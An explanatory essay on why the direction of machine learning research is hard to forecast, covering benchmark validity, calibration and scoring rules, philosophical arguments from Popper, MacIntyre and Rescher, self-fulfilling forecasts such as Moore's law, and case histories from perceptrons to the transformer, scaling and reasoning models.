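# Why the direction of machine learning research is hard to forecast, and how to reason under that uncertainty

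## What it means to forecast machine learning research

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer system learns a task from examples, whereas older methods relied on rules written by a programmer. The leading systems of the 2020s, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors over billions or trillions of examples. Forecasting research in this field means stating in advance, preferably with a probability, how good such systems will become, which ideas will improve them, or which results other people will rely on.

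### How the field advances

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes progress at the frontier to computation, data and algorithms. Each year, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of between two and six.

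"Algorithms" covers both a network's architecture and its training method. The architecture is how the network's units are connected and how information passes between them. Most leading models use the transformer, a 2017 architecture whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input most relevant to the part being processed. The training method determines what the network learns from and which outputs are rewarded. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text and images. Then they post-train it, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Until about the end of 2024, gains came largely from using larger models, more data and more computation in pre-training. Since then, Bengio and colleagues report, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer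 before they answer.

Researchers track progress in machine learning by comparing systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability a benchmark is supposed to capture from the task and metric that stand in for it. In the GSM8K benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

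A benchmark can be a poor stand-in for the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a fifth did not define the ability being tested. They also point out that a benchmark built from a calculator-free exam contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a useful check of whether scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate more closely with each other than with scores on geography trivia. If they don't, it is hard to argue that either benchmark measures anything specifically mathematical. The claim that AI will be good at mathematics by a certain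 date therefore needs more support than a forecast of its benchmark score.

### Pace, source and importance

Pace is how fast performance rises. One forecasting question about pace is *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* on Manifold, a prediction market where users trade with play money. The question resolves to the highest reported accuracy, as of 31 December 2026, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Traders put a probability on each of eight score ranges, from under 30% to 90% or more.

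A forecast can be about the source of progress, meaning which idea or method will raise performance. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the record on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold reproduces their bet as a market called *Is attention all you need?*

Importance is how much a result matters to others. Another Manifold question is which AI paper will have the most citations in 2030. Anyone could settle it given a named database and a counting date, though citations are only a proxy for importance. Importance also depends partly on surprise, since a result everybody expected changes few plans.

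A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on another. By an earlier estimate, the efficiency of language model training improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most single innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Combining experiments, estimates from the literature and extrapolation, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of computation, and two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time, and a better rule for dividing computation between the size of the model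 and the amount of data. The 88% is a rough figure because it depends heavily on extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights. Someone in 2012 who guessed a steady rate of improvement could have been right about the pace without foreseeing transformers.

The same experiments show that an advance can come from a new algorithm but owe much of its importance to growth in computing power. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy performance threshold and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold at the computation levels of 2017, and to several hundred-fold by 2023. A researcher who picked the right architecture in 2017 after testing it on small models would still have underrated it, because much of its value depended on computing power that researchers did not yet have.

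A forecaster can just as easily be right about the source of progress and wrong about its pace. Someone might have predicted correctly in 2022 that transformers would still dominate in 2025, but expected far less from them than they delivered. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) write in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while longer-term progress in many technologies has been strikingly regular. If that is true of machine learning, success at forecasting the pace of progress is weak evidence of an ability to forecast its source.

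### Probabilities, base rates and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event or spreads probability over a range of outcomes. The second kind gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers and reported, for each of a set of AI milestones, the years between the 25% and 75% points of the combined forecast. Each of these ranges is a 50% interval, so over many milestones about half of the true dates should fall inside their intervals.

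Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If a new architecture had taken over the field in two of the past twenty years, to use invented figures, the base rate would be 10% a year. Choosing comparable cases is difficult, because counting only language models, or counting every minor variant as a new architecture, would give a different number.

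Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster lacks what statisticians call refinement or sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

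The Brier score captures both qualities. For one event it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Averaged over many forecasts it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}$$

The two parts come from grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the frequency of the event in the group. The refinement error is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, which is high when a group mixes events that happened with events that did not. The forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.25, which add up to a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the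 dry ones is badly calibrated, since it rains on all of the "75%" days, but has a refinement error of 0. This person's Brier score is 0.0625, much better than the calibrated forecaster's.

In research, too, a forecaster who gave every promising idea the base rate of success might be perfectly calibrated but would be useless to a funder who has ten proposals and can fund only two. Foster and Hart add that simple procedures can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, with no knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration alone does not prove expertise.

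### Scoring a surprise

Suppose one forecaster gives an advance a 3% chance, another gives it 9%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.03)² = 0.941 and (1 − 0.09)² = 0.828. The main alternative, the log score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is again better, and the first forecaster scores 3.51 and the second 2.41.

Both rules are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they really believe. Both also rank the 9% forecaster ahead. They part company as the stated probability shrinks:

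| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.828 | 2.41 | 0.0081 | 0.094 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 3.51 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

A Brier score on a single event cannot exceed 1, so once a forecast is below a few percent, lowering it further barely worsens the score if the event happens. Under the log score, each tenfold cut in the probability adds another 2.3 to the penalty, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

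This matters for AI because many of the advances people most want warning of looked improbable beforehand. The 3% and 9% are close to two real forecasts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people selected for a strong record on earlier questions) had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and specialists in the subject had put it at 8.6%.

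In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) considers an event whose true probability is 10%. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible does better on average. Jewson finds this absurd and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. The log score ranks the 25% forecaster higher, but only once the event has occurred. Over ten trials there is about a 35% chance that it never does, in which case the 0% forecaster does better under both rules, so changing the scoring rule doesn't make up for a short record.

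The log score also has critics, who object to its heavy penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) responds that the score is good at exposing overconfident forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. That distinction usually matters for surprising advances, since a laboratory or a government would prepare differently for a 1-in-30 chance than for a 1-in-3,000 chance. The drawback is that a single miss can dominate a forecaster's record, because an event that happens after being given a 0.1% chance is penalized as much as ten forecasts of 50%. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses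 the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Forecasting requires an agreed outcome. A forecast question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a prediction, and a resolution date, when someone judges the outcome against the written criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the question came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has specified how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants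 would regularly sell cultured meat, which needed an arbiter five years later because the parties had not precisely defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant".

Even a question with precise criteria can fail to measure what it was meant to measure. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of when a program with no hardcoded knowledge will play Angry Birds at superhuman level. Few people were still entering the yearly competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would try, even though the question seems to be about how difficult physical reasoning is.

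Questions about pace at least resolve to a number, often one that a third party publishes, but they still need fall-back clauses. The FrontierMath question will be resolved on an updated version of the benchmark if the organisation behind it issues one of comparable difficulty. That clause was prudent, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

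Importance has no natural unit, so the question writer has to use someone else's measure of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organisation relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort a separate set of unsolved problems into tiers of significance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes a panel question about when AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list that mathematicians chose in 2000. In both cases, importance is judged before the result is known, which prevents hindsight from affecting the judgement but excludes discoveries that nobody thought to list.

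This last difficulty is worst for questions about source, because the winning method may not have a name when somebody writes the question. Nobody in 2016 could have asked whether transformers would replace LSTMs. A careful question writer could have listed the known architectures and added "something else". A forecaster who put 60% on "something else" would have scored well, but the forecast would not have helped a laboratory decide what to build.

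Naming a method in a forecasting question doesn't remove all ambiguity. *Will the first AGI be a transformer*, a question about the first artificial general intelligence, has to specify that a model qualifies if attention layers carry most of the information passed between pieces of text, and that linear attention counts but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations do not. If about half of that information passed through attention layers in a hybrid model, the answer could depend on a technicality. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) closely resembles the Frankle–Rush wager. It has stood at 98% with 19 forecasters, while the Manifold market has stood at 64%. The wording probably doesn't explain the gap, since Manifold's "transformer-like" is looser and should have produced the higher probability.

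One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they now thought researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better training by reinforcement learning instead. If the trader is right, forecasters who put 98% on transformers will score very well for predicting no change in a part of the system where little was happening, and the question won't have covered the real source of progress.

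Even after the research is done, it is hard to say how much each method contributed. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement. Because the gains overlap, each method's share depends on the order in which the methods are added. A question about which method contributed most therefore also needs a rule for dividing the credit, written before the result is known.

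## Theoretical arguments that discoveries cannot be predicted

Forecasts of research often fail for practical reasons, such as too little data or a badly worded question. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that nobody could predict certain discoveries, however much evidence they had. If they are right, some of the questions people ask about machine learning can't be answered even with better methods, and it is hard to tell which ones.

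### Popper's argument

The best-known argument is Karl Popper's. Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social science exists mainly to predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. His 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), reduces the argument to five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
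2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because resources were limited and the population was growing. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. But the example is weaker than it looks, because his mistake was to leave out the growth of farming knowledge. A forecaster could have allowed for rising harvests without knowing which techniques would raise them.

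Popper himself limited the conclusion. He still thought economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the outcome. Forecasts of research are predictions of new knowledge, so this limit does not exempt them, and the argument against them depends entirely on step 2.

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes in English Popper's short defence of the claim that discoveries cannot be predicted: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The post gives the internet as an example, since anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

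Part of this reasoning is valid. People can only know things that are true, so if a forecaster knows today that researchers will know in 2030 that a certain method works, then the method does work, and the forecaster can already infer as much. A similar rule holds for probabilities:

$$P(\text{the method works}) \ge P(\text{researchers will know in 2030 that it works})$$

Someone who thinks it 70% likely that researchers will have established by 2030 that the method works must already think it at least 70% likely that it does work. But a 70% chance is a useful forecast even though it falls well short of knowledge. The argument also fails when the forecast is only that researchers will find out by 2030 whether the method works, because a forecaster can be confident of that and have no idea what the answer will be.

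Popper admitted that the short defence was not a proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that any attempt gives its answer only after the event. For example, suppose a computer has to predict what it will print at noon tomorrow, and the only way to find out is to carry out the same calculation. It will not have the answer before noon. A faster computer could get the answer sooner, but Popper extends the claim to "societies" of predictors. If the two machines belong to one society, the faster one has produced the society's result early rather than predicted it. An AI system built to forecast AI research would be in the same position once it started contributing to that research.

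The claim that discoveries cannot be predicted is about their results, but a forecaster can know a good deal about a result without knowing the result itself. A computer calculating the trillionth decimal digit of π can't print the digit before computing it, but its operator can estimate when the calculation will finish and what it will cost, and can give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance.

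Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Historical Laws* (1959), complained that he often could not identify the theory Popper was attacking, and Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. Marcuse's complaint also applies to machine learning, since few people who forecast a benchmark score believe in laws of history. They put probabilities on a range of scores, which Popper's argument does not rule out.

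### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gives a more concrete version in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that this description has just invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that no one can predict an invention that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

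The argument covers only radically new ideas, meaning those that people cannot assemble from concepts they already have. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane, but MacIntyre does not count this as a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas.

Probably few advances in machine learning are new in this sense. In 2016 the word "transformer" did not yet refer to a neural network, but researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs, and someone could have described a network that kept the attention and dropped the step-by-step reading. They had no good reason to favor that design over all the others. There are 1,140 ways to choose three components from only 20, even before deciding how to connect them. This makes it very hard to forecast where progress will come from, but more search or more evidence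 would reduce the difficulty.

The Stone Age forecaster could also have described the invention by what it would do. He could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way to move a heavy load with much less effort than dragging it. Others could check that prediction, and he could make it without knowing about rims or hubs. Benchmark forecasts work the same way, and superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 without needing to know how to build the system. Also, someone who can describe a wheel or a neural network still has to get one working, and may not know how valuable it will be, as happened with the transformer.

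A related argument is that even forecasters who have all the necessary concepts lack the evidence to predict a discovery. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), a post on a University of Turku project blog, considers a theory that implies something surprising. If scientists do not yet believe the surprising implication, they also lack enough justification for the theory. Discovering that the implication is true gives them that justification, but by then it is too late to predict the discovery.

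This argument overstates how certain a prediction must be. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, with a collider they had built partly to look for it. They could justify the expense without being sure that the particle existed, because the theory that predicted it had enough other support.

MacIntyre also argues from mathematical logic. He considers a program that takes in the present state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians, and identifies some of the unproved statements that someone will prove within ten years. He thinks such a program would need a decision procedure, which here means a mechanical method that always correctly determines whether a statement is provable. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church showed that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. MacIntyre infers that the future of mathematics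 is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

The conclusion does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out a method that is right about every statement, and MacIntyre's program only has to identify some. The program could give no answer on hard cases, or give probabilities, which would only have to be well calibrated. Also, any proof that people write down within ten years has a limited length, and a computer could in principle search every proof up to that length. The search would take far too long in most cases, but Church's theorem does not rule it out. MacIntyre says that he has not offered a strict proof that these things are unpredictable, only that he can make no sense of the suggestion that some genius might one day predict them.

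### What a forecaster can say without having the idea

Nicholas Rescher, who developed a general theory of prediction in *Predicting the Future*, sees no difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, but thinks nobody can foresee its detailed content. In *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012), he treats this as an extreme case of a trade-off that affects every estimate, in which more detail means less certainty. For example, someone looking at a tree might estimate its height at around 25 feet, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and be completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards.

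Forecasts of AI research can be arranged in the same way. It is safe to predict that AI systems will be better at mathematics in three years. It is riskier to predict their score on a particular benchmark, riskier still to predict that a new training method will cause the improvement, and close to hopeless to describe a method that nobody has thought of. Each step adds information that a laboratory could use. The safest forecasts, like a constant 50% chance of rain, are little help with a decision.

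The approach that will solve a problem is sometimes known before the problem is solved, so Rescher goes too far when he adds that *how* science will solve a problem is always hidden beforehand. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a much faster and more refined version of that approach. The Frankle–Rush bet on transformers is also about a known approach, and either side could have good reasons for its position without contradicting Popper or MacIntyre.

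The post from Turku makes a similar point about expensive experiments. Governments pay for fusion experiments because the experiments have a good chance of settling whether fusion will be commercially useful, not because governments can predict the answer. A laboratory planning a large training run can likewise ask whether the run will be informative before asking whether it will succeed.

Rescher says that even the best-qualified scientists have a poor record as forecasters. He cites the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan, who dismissed the chemist Frederick Soddy's speculations about atomic bombs and thought it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Millikan was badly wrong, but Soddy was right in outline, even before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, the process that atomic bombs would use. The episode shows that experts can reject a good forecast, but it doesn't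 show that there was no good forecast to accept.

Two of Rescher's other points are harder to answer. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered, because they know the size of the Earth and can compare the explored part with the whole. Nobody can make a similar estimate for knowledge, because the total amount is unknown. A forecaster can measure how fast language models have become more efficient, but cannot calculate what fraction of the possible gains researchers have already found. An extrapolated trend may therefore reach a limit that the past data do not reveal.

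Rescher also argues that the most important innovations are the least predictable, because being unpredictable is part of what makes them important. This is partly true by definition if importance means changing what people expected, but less true if it means usefulness. Cheap fusion power, for example, would matter enormously even though people have expected it for decades. The claim holds best for discoveries that raise new questions. Rescher thinks people could not have asked most of today's scientific questions a generation earlier, and a forecaster cannot assign probabilities to the answers to a question no one can yet formulate.

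A version of this problem affects the choice of research projects. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* reports an argument, made by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and taken up by Shaw in 2022, that reviewers can tell only in hindsight which projects were worth pursuing. Reviewers judge a proposal by their current beliefs, but a successful project may overturn those beliefs, as Galileo's did. According to the argument, the right standard is the one that exists after the project has finished. The post replies that this assumes a radical change in knowledge, and that current standards hold up if current theories do. Because reviewers do not know beforehand whether current theories will hold up, the post recommends working through several scenarios with different assumptions about how much science will change. That would help a funder avoid relying on one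 view of the future, though the funder would still need probabilities to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about research can affect what it predicts, because researchers and their funders read it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect created in his own work.

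A prediction can make its own fulfilment more or less likely. McDonough suggests that Marx helped defeat his own prediction of socialist revolution, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them. In research, a promising forecast is more likely to attract people and money. MacIntyre accepted that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. Someone who persuades a field that a problem is nearly solved may therefore help it get solved sooner.

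This does not make accurate public forecasts impossible. Suppose a research direction has a 20% chance of success if everyone thinks it hopeless, and that confidence attracts effort, so that publishing a probability *p* changes the chance of success to 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecaster who publishes 20% raises the true chance to 32% and is wrong. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is the one that solves

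$$p = 0.2 + 0.6p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.5$$

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if people's reactions change smoothly with the published figure, at least one forecast will remain correct after people react to it.

Funding often doesn't change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a funder backs a project only if the published forecast is at least 50%, and the project has a 60% chance of success with the money and a 10% chance without it. Forecasts of 60% and 10% would then both be correct. Over many such projects, a forecaster who always said 60% and another who always said 10% could both be perfectly calibrated, and neither record would show which projects deserved the money. Now suppose instead that a forecast of 50% or more attracts more teams and cuts each team's chance of getting there first from 70% to 30%. No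 published forecast would then be correct, because anything below 50% would be too low and anything from 50% up would be too high.

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the projected pace to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what manufacturers would have to achieve, up to about 15 years ahead, to stay on the trend. The international roadmap marked in red the requirements that no one yet knew how to meet in production. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of forecast, which gave dates for solutions that the engineers could not describe.

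A shared target helped because a new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, materials and design software at about the same time. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes early and may lose its customers if it finishes late. If every firm expects the next doubling in two years, each has a reason to be ready by then. But the roadmaps cannot be the whole explanation, because the trend was about three decades old when they began. A target also could not overcome physical limits. Clock speeds had risen steadily too, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, even as the number of components kept growing.

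Keeping to the target also took increasing effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the two-year doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry had made the easiest improvements first. Moore's law therefore looks more like a forecast of what would happen if the industry kept increasing its effort than of what would happen regardless. Anyone who extends such a curve is also predicting, usually without saying so, that people will keep funding the work.

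Forecasts of AI progress rest on the same kind of assumption. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown quickly partly because investors and laboratories expect more of it to produce better systems. If they stopped expecting this, the growth would slow, and progress probably would too. Beliefs about the source of progress can also be self-fulfilling. A laboratory that expects transformers to stay dominant will design its software around them and test fewer alternatives, so a better architecture could go unnoticed for years. Forecasters who predicted that transformers would stay dominant would be right, but this would be little evidence that transformers were the best choice.

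### Regular totals from unpredictable parts

Even if these arguments are correct, a field can advance at a steady rate while its individual discoveries come as surprises. Insurers similarly predict the number of house fires in a year without knowing which houses will burn. Suppose a field runs 100 projects with independent outcomes, each with a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3. With 10,000 projects, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30. The standard deviation has fallen from 30% of the expected number to 3%, although nobody has become better at predicting which projects will succeed.

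Independence does most of the work in that example, and research projects are not independent. They share hardware, methods and fashions. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of successes among *n* projects, each with probability *p*, is

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With 10,000 projects and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of the total number of successes rises from 30 to about 670. The total is then nearly as hard to predict as the success of a few projects. A popular forecast can make this worse by leading researchers to pursue the same direction, so that their projects succeed or fail together.

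Machine learning gives a further reason for caution, because the advances that make up its total progress differ greatly in size. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to just two changes, and averaging does little to smooth a total that depends on two large steps. However, many technologies have improved at strikingly regular rates over long periods, so trends may also be kept steady by something besides averaging, such as rising effort towards a shared target, as seems to have happened with chips.

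We cannot determine by logic how much of this regularity machine learning has. MacIntyre suggested that social scientists keep careful records of their failed predictions and study them, and he guessed that the errors would not be randomly distributed.

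## Case histories of where past advances came from

Four of machine learning's largest advances cover much of the path from the first neural networks to the AI systems of the mid-2020s. Documents written at the time are the best guide to what researchers expected before each advance, because people often remember a success as more obvious than it was.

### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

The earliest neural networks, called perceptrons, had one layer of adjustable weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Extra layers remove the limit, but nobody had a good way to train them. The University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* describes how researchers came to see neural networks as a dead end.

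Backpropagation works backwards from a neural network's error to calculate how each weight should change. Paul Werbos analysed it in a 1974 thesis but did not publish the idea until 1982. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues reinvented it in 1981, then dropped it because it did badly on the first problem they tried. Hinton returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked well, as he recalled in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

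By the mid-1990s banks were using a neural network to process cheques, but according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the same approach did poorly on larger and more complex images. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 a theory would explain why large networks trained by backpropagation worked so well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called the support vector machine, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both predictions were wrong. Vapnik's was closer to prevailing opinion at the time, and in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

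Even the advocates of deep learning, who correctly expected networks with many layers to learn better features than people could design, misjudged which training method would succeed. In June 2012 the conference tutorial *Deep Learning Methods for Vision* (Fergus, Lee and colleagues, 2012) promoted networks that learned features from images without labels. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2012) also presented unsupervised training methods. That autumn a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. It had learned from more than a million labelled images by ordinary backpropagation.

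Hinton attributed the long delay to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. The initial weights had also been too small, so the error signal faded before it reached the early layers. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, supplied much of the missing speed. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another project did the same task with two cores and four GPUs (Sara Hooker, *The Hardware Lottery*, 2020).

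### The transformer, 2017

Before the transformer, the best translation systems used recurrent networks such as LSTMs, often with attention added. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention but removed the recurrence. The resulting model beat earlier systems on two translation tasks and took much less time to train.

Three experts reviewed *Attention is All you Need* (2017) for the NIPS conference before it was accepted. One called it a clear accept and predicted a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly", noting that many people were already trying to replicate it, but found none of the underlying techniques strikingly novel. Another put the improvement at about one point on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, and wanted a test on long sentences.

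The first reviewer judged the paper's importance well, but only within language processing. None of the three reviewers discussed images, general-purpose chatbots, or whether the design's advantage would grow with more computation. They were assessing a translation paper, so their silence on these topics is only weak evidence that they expected nothing more. Still, the evidence they had was a modest gain in translation quality and a large gain in training speed.

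The speed came from processing all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network processes them one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle.

### Scaling language models, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word of a text and then trained it further for each task. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) kept broadly the same design. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

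Some people did expect gains from scale. A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that can use more computation work best in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision, though, and he did not mention large language models. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that error in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grew, and they expected larger models to keep improving. GPT-3 confirmed this within months. But the curve does not show which tasks a model will be able to do at a given level of error.

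Kaplan's team was also wrong about how to divide computation between model size and data. Under their rule, a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results over the range Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger scales.

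In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that larger models and more data accounted for about 93% of the improvement in next-word prediction between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

### Reasoning trained on checkable answers, 2024 to 2025

A 2021 essay had predicted chatbots and agents. By 2023 developers were post-training language models largely on human ratings of their answers. The models could write out intermediate steps, but they often made mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Late in 2023 Dwarkesh Patel reported in *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he talked to at big laboratories were quite confident they could get self-play to work, meaning that a model would improve by learning from reasoning it had generated itself. They would not give him details because the work was confidential.

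They were right about the direction. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one in January 2025. Patel's case for self-play had depended on models being better at judging reasoning than at producing it. But no model had to judge the reasoning in DeepSeek's basic version, because fixed rules checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct and whether code passed its tests.

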